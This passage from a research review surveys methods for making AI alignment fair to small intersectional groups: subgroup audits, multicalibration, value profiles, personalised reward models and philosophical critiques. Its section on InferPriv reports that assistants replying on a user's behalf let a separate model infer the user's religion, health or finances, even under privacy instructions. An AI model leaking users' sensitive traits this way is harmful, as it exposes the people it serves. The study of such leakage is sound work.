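and the program passes if this is below a chosen limit for all of them. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144 full combinations, so checking each in turn soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is essentially the same problem as predicting the program's decisions from people's protected attributes. No fast method is guaranteed to solve that problem every time, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well. The researchers also built a training procedure in which one algorithm repeatedly looks for the worst-treated subgroup and another adjusts the program in response.

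Doubling the number of yes-or-no attributes from 10 to 20 multiplies the possible combinations by about a thousand but only roughly doubles the data the audit needs. But the audit multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. If the limit is 1%, a subgroup that makes up 0.168% of the population will always pass, even if the program rejects everyone in it. Kearns and colleagues included this weighting because data on tiny subgroups are too noisy to judge them by.

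*Multicalibration* is a related standard for programs that predict probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup on a list, including overlapping ones. For a reward model, this would mean that when it gives an answer a 70% chance of winning a comparison, about 70% of queer believers prefer that answer. A model that had learned only believers' average view would fail this check.

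Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, showed how to do this efficiently, but only for "large subsets" of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the amount of data required. In the worst case, when the list of groups can grow as the error shrinks, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. With a short, fixed list of groups, both take about 100 times as much. The paper's error measure also weights each group's error by the group's size, so it too can miss large errors in a very small group.

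*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) is the closest attempt to bring such guarantees to preference data. Its method, GLHF, uses one comparison from each person, along with which listed groups they belong to, and can give different people different answers. It aims to ensure that no group would, on average, much prefer some fixed mix of answers to what the model gives its members. The groups can overlap, and the method doesn't need a separate model for every combination, which could mean 2^*K* models for *K* groups.

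In their formula, the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding another group requires very little extra data. But the number needed is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share doubles it. With four possible answers, ten groups and 95% confidence, the formula's guarantee covers a group only once the data include roughly 2,800 of its members.

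Guarantees like this are usually pessimistic, and GLHF did well in a small experiment. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. For each group, they divided the benefit from its best fixed mix by the benefit from the trained model, so a ratio of 1 means that the model does as well as that mix. The worst-served group's ratio was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a standard method that ignores groups. GLHF's ratio should also be closer to 1 when most of a group's members share a favourite answer, as queer believers do in the faith example. But queer believers would have to be listed as a separate group, and the user would have to be identified as a member.

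### Judging fairness from small samples

If a chatbot fails two of the three queer believers who test it, that could be bad luck or a serious fault. Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements for a fairness measure that has to deal with such small groups:

- **Minimal justice.** The standard must not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones. Kearns and colleagues' measure fails, because a group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large and still pass.
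- **Consistent conceptualization.** A measure should apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions. They argue that one proposed by Molina and Loiseau fails, because it defines fairness as equality but tolerates severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.
- **Incentive compatibility.** A measure shouldn't reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know are wrong. Suppose a program is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, Kearns and colleagues' measure gives an unfairness score of 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.14.

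Most of these criticisms follow from the definitions and didn't need an experiment. The exception is the last one, which Himmelreich and colleagues tested on real data, showing results for four datasets. In two, the unfairness score rose for every small group as they added more of its members, and in the other two it rose at least initially for nearly all of them. When they enlarged the whole dataset evenly, the score stayed steady or fell.

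Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether a model works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. They calculate a range for the model's accuracy in each group, where *m* is the accuracy observed and *n* is the number of people:

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

An "optimist" judges the model by the top of the range and a "pessimist" by the bottom, both using the group with the lowest result. If a model is right for three of five people in a group, its accuracy could plausibly be as high as 96%, which the optimist uses, or as low as 24%, which the pessimist uses. If it is right for 60 of 100, the optimist uses 68% and the pessimist 52%.

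The choice determines whether the group or the developer is worse off when data is missing. The optimist will pass almost any model on a tiny group, which could discourage a developer from looking further, while the pessimist will fail the model until the developer has collected enough data to show that it works. For an intersection that has long been overlooked, the pessimist's rule seems safer, though a strict version might fail every existing model.

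Himmelreich and colleagues tested these two measures on 18 benchmark datasets, on subjects such as income and reoffending, to see whether collecting more data would make a model look worse. Both measures generally improved as they added members of the group with the lowest result, although in theory the optimist's might not have. But they measured accuracy partly on the same people they had used to train the models, which tends to make models look better than they are. The formula also fails when a model is right about everyone in a tiny group. The margin is then zero, so even the pessimist's measure would give 100% accuracy based on a single person.

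In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether a program refuses a group at a different rate from everyone else, and choose the test according to how much data they have. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 refusals and 30 approvals, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely, updates that with the data, and reports a violation only if the resulting 95% range for the difference in rates excludes zero.

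This makes it possible to work out in advance what a small group can reveal:

| Overall refusal rate | Refusals needed to show that a group is worse off |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 out of 10 |
| 40% | 8 out of 10 |
| 50% | 9 out of 10 |
| 90% | 35 out of 35 |

When 90% of people are refused, a statistical test can't show discrimination against a group of 34, even if the program refuses all of them. Ferrara (2026) calls this a "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. If a test finds no violation there, it means only that the group was too small for the test to detect one, but a company could easily present the result as proof of fairness.

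On datasets about income and reoffending, the tests gave different results from the common rule of flagging any gap above 10 percentage points. That rule flagged small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance, and it missed a smaller gap in a group large enough to leave little doubt that the gap was real. Ferrara and colleagues also found that no single cutoff on Kearns and colleagues' measure separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

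Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an audit of 2,592 subgroups could produce up to about 130 of them even if the program is perfectly fair. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make real problems harder to detect in the smallest groups. Himmelreich and colleagues leave open how to correct for this when groups overlap.

### Which remedies have reached language models?

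Researchers have tried some of these remedies on preferences or opinions, but mostly on simulated ones:

| Remedy | What researchers tried it on |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers per cell | People's safety ratings of AI-generated images (DIVE) |
| Partial pooling | Analysis of people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations (Homan and colleagues), but not training |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Language models, with preferences simulated by GPT-4 |
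| APPA | Language models, with survey answers predicted by another model |
| GLHF | People's coffee ratings, and ratings of six answers to one question generated by a language model |
| Subgroup auditing | Classifiers |
| Optimist's and pessimist's measures | Classifiers |
| Size-adaptive tests | Classifiers |

The tests would be the easiest to carry over because they need only a yes-or-no result for each person. A developer could ask users whether a reply helped and compare queer believers' answers with everyone else's. If 30% of users overall said no, the size-adaptive test would detect a problem in a group of ten queer believers if at least six said no, and in a group of three only if all three did.

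## Should models learn from individuals or shared values in place of demographic groups?

Most of the remedies in the previous section start from a list of groups, so they do little for any group left off it. A developer could avoid the list by learning from each person's choices instead. A queer believer would then have her own record of preferences, and nobody would have to decide in advance which of her identities matters.

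### Why group labels predict individuals poorly

The main argument for dropping groups is that even an accurate group average can be useless for predicting what one member will do (the ecological fallacy described earlier). Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would call a certain comment toxic. A large survey would easily detect that difference, but knowing it wouldn't help anyone guess individual ratings. If half the raters are women, someone who always guesses "toxic" will be right 55% of the time. Someone who knows each rater's gender will also be right 55% of the time, with about 60% accuracy for women and 50% for men.

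In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographic groups add to a model of individual raters. They used toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans, who had each judged about 22 online comments. The baseline model had a separate final layer for each rater, trained only on that rater's judgments. They then added layers that all members of a demographic group shared. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

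Adding group layers made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with the shuffled groups. But the model already had a layer for each rater, so the experiment shows only that group membership adds little when the model has already learned from a person's past ratings. It also tested one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show whether combinations of attributes would do better.

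Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested combinations of demographic traits with a newer and larger language model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it on five datasets of texts that 2,614 Americans had rated for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Some versions of the model were given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographic traits (gender, age, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

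The four attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, which at first seemed to reverse the earlier finding. But the ID number helped much more, and adding the attributes to it brought no substantial further gain. The attributes barely improved predictions for people who weren't in the training data.

Attributes improved predictions most for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, and little for raters with common combinations. A unique combination worked like an ID number, so the model had learned one person's habits. A group-conditioned model could therefore seem accurate for a rare intersection when it has only memorised the one member it was trained on. A developer would have to test it on other people from the same intersection to find out.

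The evidence is mixed, since Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics helped more than ID numbers did. Their own data also left out religion and sexual orientation.

### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing people by what they care about. One language model reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a short list of values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior". A second model uses the list to predict how that person will rate other items. On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. People can also read a profile and correct it.

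The researchers then grouped raters by value profile:

1. They picked 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. The second model calculated how well each candidate predicted each rater's past ratings.
3. A search looked for the two, four or eight candidates that gave the best predictions overall, with each rater assigned to whichever candidate fitted best.
4. New raters joined the cluster whose profile best fitted some of their own ratings.

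The table shows how often the model predicted a new rater's answers correctly:

| Information about the rater | Opinion survey | Hate speech | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| Most informative single attribute | 59.2% (ideology) | 71.4% (importance of religion) | 71.6% (country) |
| All recorded demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| One of two clusters | 59.3% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
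| One of four clusters | 60.1% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| One of eight clusters | 60.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Own value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Up to 16 or 32 past ratings | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

For chatbot safety, two clusters added almost four points and country added nothing, which supports the claim in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) that the clusters are "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size. But in the opinion survey, four clusters beat political ideology by less than a point, and they largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. For hate speech, two clusters did slightly worse than no information.

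The comparison also favours the clusters, because a developer has to see some of a person's ratings before assigning them to one, but can use a demographic label without any. For hate speech and chatbot safety, a single past rating was more useful than all the recorded demographics together. In the opinion survey, it took between 8 and 16 past answers to match the demographics.

The safety ratings come from DICES, where Homan and colleagues looked for effects of race and gender. The two clusters in that dataset differed mainly in how readily people found a conversation toxic. When Sorensen and colleagues used four clusters, the clusters cut across every demographic group almost evenly. Knowing that a rater is strict makes her ratings easier to predict, but it doesn't help a chatbot choose between two harmless answers to her question.

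### Learning a reward for each person or type

A chatbot that personalises its answers needs to know which answers a person prefers. Several methods learn this by giving each user their own version of the reward model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate what users share from what is personal:

score for a user = features of the answer × (shared weights + that user's weights)

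They tried this on PRISM and on 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the shared weights correctly predicted about 67% of new comparisons, compared with 64% for the standard reward model they started from. Adding the personal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points and brought no gain even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

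To check that the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with strongly conflicting tastes. Each user's own weights predicted 91% of their choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. The method also recovered a strong artificial preference they added to PRISM's data. So if people in these datasets had strong personal preferences of the kind the method tests for, it would probably have found them. They acknowledge that it could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents in another way.

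These results seem to conflict with *Beyond Demographics*, where ID numbers helped a lot. One likely reason is that the earlier experiments predicted individual ratings, which are much easier to predict if the model can learn how strict each rater is. When someone chooses between two answers, strictness mostly cancels out. The result for choices is also an average over all topics. A queer believer might want the same answers as everyone else about cooking and very different ones about her congregation, but a few questions about her congregation would hardly change the average.

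Published results for these methods also need checking. Eldagla and colleagues found a flaw in the code for LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind. The code stored preferred replies as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so a model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation alone. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the standard reward model.

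A developer can also learn from types of user, which needs less data per person. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, adapt a common training method that judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Their version, developed at Apple, judges it against the rewards that the user's cluster usually gets:

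advantage = (reward − cluster's average reward) / cluster's standard deviation

An answer that earns 0.5 counts as a success for a cluster that averages 0.3, but as a failure for one that averages 0.8. This stops training from favouring users who are easy to please. In a test on film recommendations for about 6,000 users, the model picked the right film from four options 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the standard method.

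The method requires a user ID or cluster for every training example and assumes that the clusters reflect real differences in preference. In one test, on book reviews, the researchers had no user profiles and used each review's star rating as its cluster. That groups reviews by how positive they are, which is very different from grouping people by their values.

### What clusters and short histories miss

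A cluster is also an average, so it can hide a small intersection just as a demographic group can. The search for value-profile clusters is designed to reduce total prediction error, so better predictions for a few unusual people count for little. Suppose one cluster would reduce the error by one unit for each of three queer believers, while another would reduce it by 0.01 units for each of 700 other people. The second cluster reduces total error by seven units and the first by only three, so the search will select the second.

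The candidate profiles might not include any from the queer believers. If three of the 1,500 raters are queer believers and the developer picks 100 profiles at random, there is only about a 19% chance that any of their three profiles will be a candidate. Someone else's profile might suit them, but the method doesn't ensure it.

Wu and Bodhwani add that a hidden type can predict people's choices without corresponding to any real value or community. They recommend checking whether the same types reappear in new samples and whether people agree with the labels researchers give them.

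New users are also difficult to learn from because they have no past ratings. Even people with a long history may never have compared two answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could test six personalised reward models on only one family of datasets, because in the others each prompt came from a different user whose preferences nobody had recorded. Eldagla and colleagues tried learning personal weights for 60 new users. With five comparisons from each user, predictions were 1.2 percentage points worse than with the shared weights alone. More comparisons made them as good as the shared weights, but no better.

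Asking new users questions may work better than waiting for them to build up a history. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) introduces CAPE, which uses complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks each new user a few chosen questions and predicts their other preferences from the answers. CAPE matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed far fewer interactions.

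But CAPE's predictions depend on patterns in the population. One simple version uses linear regression, which normally adds up the separate effects of a person's answers. If it learned that devout people tend to want orthodox teaching and queer people tend to want advice to leave, it could make the same mistake as the additive forecast in the faith example. Avoiding that mistake would require asking the woman directly whether she wants to keep both her faith and her marriage.

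### Defaults and shared rules

Personalisation helps only the person using the model. Suppose a pastor asks a chatbot how to respond to a queer member of the congregation. A model that has learned the pastor's values may give an answer that suits the pastor, but the advice will mostly affect the congregant, whose preferences the model has not learned.

Developers also have to choose what a model does before it knows anything about a user. This default matters most to people who have good reason not to reveal who they are. Some decisions, such as which content a platform removes, have to be the same for everyone. Even if developers knew everything about every individual, they would still have to decide how to weigh people's preferences against each other, so the problems with averages and majority votes would return. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as separate from pluralism because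 predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many.

### Privacy and disclosure

Information that a woman is both queer and religious can help a model give her better advice, but it could also put her in danger. Her congregation may know she is devout, and her friends may know she is queer, without either fact causing her trouble. If someone in the congregation learns she is also queer, she could lose her family or her home.

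A model can learn either fact without her stating it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that language models can infer sensitive attributes from what users write, and that such leaks can build up over repeated interactions. A value profile would put those guesses into plain words. Sorensen and colleagues' prompt told the model that it was "okay to be speculative". They recognise the privacy risk and suggest that people could write their own profiles, choosing what to reveal.

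An assistant can also reveal stored information about a user without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a memory of an imaginary user, including records that pointed to the user's religion, health condition or finances. The models then replied to routine messages on the user's behalf, such as messages about hotel bookings and dinners. None of the tasks counted in the privacy results required the sensitive information. For a user with diabetes, a reply might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

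A separate model read each exchange and made three guesses about the user. Even when the researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, the guesses were often right:

| Assistant | Named the attribute | Let the other model infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

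Each assistant wrote five replies per case, and a case counted if any of them was revealing, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The last column also subtracts correct guesses made when the memory held no sensitive records. Huang and colleagues didn't test sexual orientation, but a request for one double bed for two women could reveal it in the same way.

The privacy instruction roughly halved these leaks for some models and hardly affected how well they completed their tasks, so it is worth using. A safer option for a queer believer may be to explain her situation in a single conversation that the assistant doesn't store. Clustering could also help, since a company could keep a cluster number instead of a detailed profile. But a cluster small enough to reflect her views could reveal who she is, and a larger one protects her privacy by mixing her with people unlike her.

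### Why keep demographic records?

Developers can stop conditioning models on demographic data and still record it. Without such records, they may not notice that a model serves some groups badly.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to judge how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the results with the ratings of different groups of Americans. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models' judgments were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Telling an instruction-tuned model to judge as a member of a particular group made little difference on average, because it moved the models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. These shifts were largest when judging offensiveness, where naming two attributes made the harm worse.

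This is strong evidence against using demographic prompting to represent minorities. But the researchers could find the problem only because the raters had reported their race and education. They stopped at two attributes because narrower groups had too few raters, so even this audit could miss problems in a small intersection.

Sorensen and colleagues agree that demographic records remain important for checking fairness. They also suggest finding badly served people without those records, by looking for raters whose answers even the best-fitting profile predicts poorly. That could pick out a queer believer whom no cluster fits, but it would also pick out people who answered carelessly. It also wouldn't show whether the people it found had anything in common.

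Rastogi and colleagues make a stronger case for demographics, which they call a "crucial proxy" for viewpoint because people who share an age, gender and ethnicity may have had similar experiences of harm. In one simulation with their DIVE data, they drew small panels of raters to judge whether images were safe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that panels of everyone else tended to pass.

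The differences between individuals were much smaller. If we pick one Black and one white rater at random, the probability that the Black rater gives an image the higher harm score is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This is the same pattern as in the toxic comment example. A demographic group can be useful for choosing a panel even if it's a poor guide to what any one person in the group thinks. Developers can also recruit by demographic group before anyone has rated anything, which they can't do with clusters. Rastogi and colleagues didn't compare demographics with value profiles, but they suggest that future research should.

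One existing dataset could be used to study queer religious women directly. The hate-speech ratings that Sorensen and colleagues used come from a larger collection by 17,280 Americans, which records gender, LGBTQ status and how important religion is to each person. If the raters resemble the American population, roughly 400 of them are queer women who have a religion. Neither Sorensen and colleagues nor Orlikowski and colleagues report results for this group. These ratings can't show what advice the women want, but they could show whether a model predicts their judgments less accurately than other people's, and whether value profiles narrow the gap.

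## Does dividing people into smaller groups do what intersectionality theory asks?

Suppose researchers used those hate-speech ratings and found that a model predicts queer religious women's judgments as accurately as anyone else's. The model would be fair to that intersection on this task by the usual definition in computer science. Some philosophers and computer scientists would disagree, because they think researchers who do this kind of work use the word "intersectional" but leave out most of the theory behind it.

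### Attributes and oppression

The philosopher Kong (2022) gives one of the fullest versions of this complaint in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* Under the usual definition, a program is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the share of people approved for a loan, is roughly equal across every combination of protected attributes. Kong argues that intersectionality is mainly about how systems such as racism and sexism work together. On her account, Black women are disadvantaged by how a racist and sexist society treats people of their race and gender, not by having those two attributes.

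Her main example is a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of face recognition programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rates were below 1% for white men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women. An obvious explanation is that the training photos included few Black women, and Kong asks why. She suggests that the low-paid workers who collected photos may have thought of white people and men as typical humans, and that engineering teams had few Black women and nobody whose job was to know about racist and sexist stereotypes. Adding photos would lower the error rate without changing any of this. Her point about the workers is only a possibility, but her general argument can hold without it, because if companies keep building datasets the same way, the next one may well have a different gap.

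Preference datasets have a similar problem, because a quota doesn't remove the reasons some queer religious women have for hiding their sexuality from a recruiter.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, which admits ten of the men and one of the women, a third of each group. Equal rates do nothing to change a field in which, by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a PhD in the US. Kong thinks the programme could fairly admit two or all three of the women. This argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because good advice, unlike a place on a course, usually isn't scarce. Her point about dignity applies to them better. She cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic websites, a harm that no approval rate would measure.

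She calls removing bias from an existing program "weak" fairness, and designing programs to make society fairer "strong" fairness. For instance, a program that predicts reoffending could help people escape poverty or addiction instead of keeping them in prison longer. It is less clear what strong fairness would require when a queer believer asks a chatbot for advice. If the chatbot challenged her congregation's teaching, it might put her at risk or push her towards something she doesn't want.

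### How 30 papers used the theory

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, checked how far AI fairness research engages with intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept 30 that had appeared in AI venues. They then looked for six core ideas from a book by the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge:

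| Core idea | Rough meaning | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | People's situations involve many factors at once | 97% |
| Social justice | Research should lead to action against injustice | 83% |
| Social inequality | Inequalities have causes and are not natural | 83% |
| Relationality | Categories, institutions and design choices shape one another | 60% |
| Social context | Place, history and the researchers' own position matter | 57% |
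| Social power | Some people make the decisions that others live with | 53% |

The reviewers used a lenient standard. They wrote three or four questions for each idea, such as whether a paper mentions power, and counted a paper as covering the idea if it answered at least one, even implicitly. When they required answers to at least three questions, the share of papers covering relationality fell from 60% to 7%, or two papers.

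Most of the papers treated intersectionality as a comparison of subgroups. One built its intersectional variable by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Some discussed power in the introduction and never returned to it. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, only 14 engaged with power, compared with two of the eight that cited none. The reviewers faulted even Kong's paper for not stating its social context.

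The percentages are rough because the sample is small, the reviewers wrote the questions themselves, and 19 of the papers may have had only one annotator. But the pattern is clear, and it probably hasn't changed much. Vethman (2025) writes that most published work on AI fairness still focuses on group fairness. Mirsch (2025) makes much the same complaint as Kong and proposes ten principles for a "substantive" alternative.

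One of Ovalle and colleagues' criticisms applies directly to partial pooling. A paper in the sample estimated results for groups with little data, such as Black women, from groups with more, such as white women and Black men. Ovalle and colleagues accept statistical methods but want researchers to state the social assumptions behind them. The assumption here is that Black women's situation resembles what one would expect from the situations of white women and Black men, which is close to what the court assumed in *DeGraffenreid*. Partial pooling is better than the court's approach in one respect, because it gives Black women's own data more weight as more of it comes in.

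### Three ways to use categories

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether comparing groups counts as intersectional research. *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (McCall, 2005) sorts the field into three approaches by how researchers treat categories.

**Intercategorical** research provisionally accepts existing categories and compares all the groups they create. McCall used this approach to study wages in American cities in 1989. On average, the wage gap between men and women was smaller in Dallas than in urban areas nationally, and larger in Detroit. Among college graduates, the gap was larger in Dallas and smaller in Detroit, so the average would have misled a graduate who chose Dallas for its small gap.

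McCall leaves open whether smaller groups differ in ways that matter, since the broad groups may sometimes describe people well enough. By her standard, Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that survey opinions are nearly the sum of the separate effects of people's demographic traits is a legitimate result for intersectional research, even though it suggests that most intersections have little additional effect.

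**Intracategorical** research examines one neglected group closely, often through interviews or personal accounts. McCall places Crenshaw's work on battered women of colour in this category. Researchers might follow a dozen queer religious women for several years to learn what they say to their families, whom they trust, and what advice has made things worse. Such a study wouldn't need 96 participants. It couldn't show how many women want each answer, but it could help a developer write candidate answers that would otherwise be missing from a preference dataset.

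**Anticategorical** researchers doubt the categories themselves. They argue that social life is too complicated for fixed groups, and that drawing boundaries between people helps create inequality. They might point out that some women who pray every day and love other women would call themselves neither "religious" nor "queer", so a survey with those boxes would miss or misdescribe them.

The intercategorical approach, the least used of these in women's studies when McCall wrote, is nearly the only one used in machine learning. Researchers who compare subgroups therefore seem to be studying intersectionality at least partly, but they are leaving out the methods they could use to interpret their numbers and check whether they have chosen the right groups.

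### Where does the dividing stop?

The judge in the General Motors case worried that protected groups would multiply without limit, and philosophers call a version of this worry the regress objection. If an average for women hides Black women, then an average for Black women hides those who are poor, disabled or queer, and so on. Kong calculates that 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion groups. Most of these groups are empty or contain one person, and equality between individuals no longer shows anything about race or gender. A developer who stops dividing earlier, for instance at groups large enough to measure, has to justify leaving out the smallest ones. Kong sees leaving them out as another form of fairness gerrymandering.

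Gasdaglis and Madva discuss this question most thoroughly, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*. They imagine twelve Asian-American women suing their employer over racial and sexual harassment. If every difference between the women matters, the employer can reply that some have Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, or that some are middle-class and others working-class, so no two of them suffered the same wrong. Intersectionality, which was meant to help people like the General Motors plaintiffs, would then protect employers from their lawsuits.

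The division does not stop at the individual, because the same woman may be in a different position when she is employed or unemployed, young or old, or the only member of her group in a room. This is a problem for personalised models too, since the answers a woman preferred while she was hiding her sexuality may be a poor guide to what she wants after she has come out to her congregation.

Gasdaglis and Madva avoid the regress by giving up the claim that all categories always interact. They treat intersectionality as a guide to research and activism, which tells people to examine categories "as if they are indefinitely mutually informing", with the aim of finding and resisting injustice. Whether two categories really interact is then something to find out. The answer can be surprising, as American pay figures for 2013 show:

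| | Pay as a share of white men's |
|---|---|
| Black men | 75.1% |
| White women | 78% |
| Black women, if the two gaps added up | 53.1% |
| Black women, actual | 64% |

Black women earned less than Black men or white women, but more than the sum of the race and gender gaps predicts. Gasdaglis and Madva think this is largely because white couples are more likely to follow traditional gender roles, which widens the gap between white men and white women. They also describe an experiment in which people suggested starting salaries for imaginary job applicants. Participants suggested lower salaries for straight Black men and gay white men than for straight white men, but not for gay Black men.

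This guide tells researchers to keep looking, but a developer has to finish a list of groups and train a model. The literature suggests several points at which to stop adding groups, and the example of the queer religious woman is a good way to test each one.

A developer could divide people only by structures of disadvantage, as Kong's argument implies. This would distinguish between a queer woman whose congregation would expel her and one whose minister would conduct her wedding, which a box marked "Christian" or "Muslim" doesn't do. But people disagree about whether a religious rule against same-sex marriage is oppression, and some queer believers accept the rule. This approach would also miss any distinctive preferences unrelated to disadvantage.

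Another option is to divide people only as far as the question requires. Helping with a spreadsheet requires no division. For advice about telling a congregation, it matters whether the woman depends on her family for housing, while her level of education may not matter much. This is probably the most practical rule for a chatbot, because it can ask her. But someone has to decide in advance which attributes could be relevant. Kong gives the example of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person who sets off airport body scanners whether the operator presses "male" or "female". Comparing false alarms for men and women wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system has no other category. Demographic Pluralism, the method that lets a language model choose the relevant attributes, has a similar gap because sexual orientation isn't among the choices.

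The people concerned could also decide which differences matter. Queer religious women might say that their denomination matters less than whether their parents know they are queer. Their answers would be a useful check on a developer's guesses. But women who are hiding their sexuality are unlikely to take part, and the women who do take part may disagree with one another. The answers would also depend on who gets to speak for the group.

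### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers know this last difficulty from debates about special rights for cultural and religious groups. Okin (1997) argues in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that many groups claiming such rights are more patriarchal than the societies around them, so the rights may strengthen men's control over women in the group. One of her examples is polygamy in France, where the government had quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. When reporters eventually interviewed some of the wives, the women called the arrangement barely tolerable in Africa and unbearable in France. In the 2005 collection *Minorities within Minorities*, Avigail Eisenberg and Jeff Spinner-Halev widened the discussion to other vulnerable people inside such groups, including gay and lesbian members.

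A 1999 book had already reprinted Okin's essay with replies. Times Higher Education's *Women and minority positions* summarises Yael Tamir's reply, which argued that group rights usually serve the conservative parts of religious communities best. Leaders suppress disagreement so that the group looks united, and people dismiss reformers as marginal or westernised and therefore unrepresentative. A queer believer who asks for affirming sources could easily hear, in the same way, that her view doesn't really represent her faith.

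These philosophers were writing about laws and leaders, but a few AI researchers have raised a similar worry about models. Oh and colleagues acknowledged that training on whole countries can obscure minorities inside them, and Vicsek and colleagues feared that chatbots that adapt to a user's culture could do the same. Peter and Devlin describe cultures as the result of continuing arguments within communities. If so, a group's average shows where an argument stands at one moment, which depends partly on who has been free to argue. An anonymous survey is better than an official statement because it includes dissenters who are willing to answer, though it leaves out those who have already left the group.

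Other writers object when outsiders decide that a community's majority view is the product of oppression. Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, which shares Okin's title, reports that some feminists consider it "intellectual colonialism" for outsiders even to raise the question. It rejects that position, but says anyone who claims rights for a group must consult its women, not only "the elders or the men".

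Okin proposed including younger women in negotiations over group rights, because older women might have too much invested in the existing order. The literary theorist Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replied that this "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'" and that Okin had ignored long-standing debates among minority intellectuals and activists. *Reclaiming Susan Okin for Feminist Democratic Theory* tries to separate her main question from language that makes minority communities sound barbaric and backward. It takes that question to be how much say women in these communities should have in democratic decisions.

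The objection matters in practice because most members of a faith may sincerely believe its teaching on marriage, and a company that discounts their view is claiming to understand them better than they understand themselves. But a chatbot can accurately report what the faith teaches and how its members disagree without settling the dispute, and then help the woman with whatever she has decided to do.

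### Asking the people concerned

Kong and Ovalle and colleagues both want researchers to work with the communities that AI systems affect. An early example for language models is the test introduced by Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*. They built it in several steps:

1. They recruited 295 LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, community chat groups and social media.
2. They asked which stereotypes had personally harmed these people. One question was about stereotypes concerning the combination of a person's gender and sexuality.
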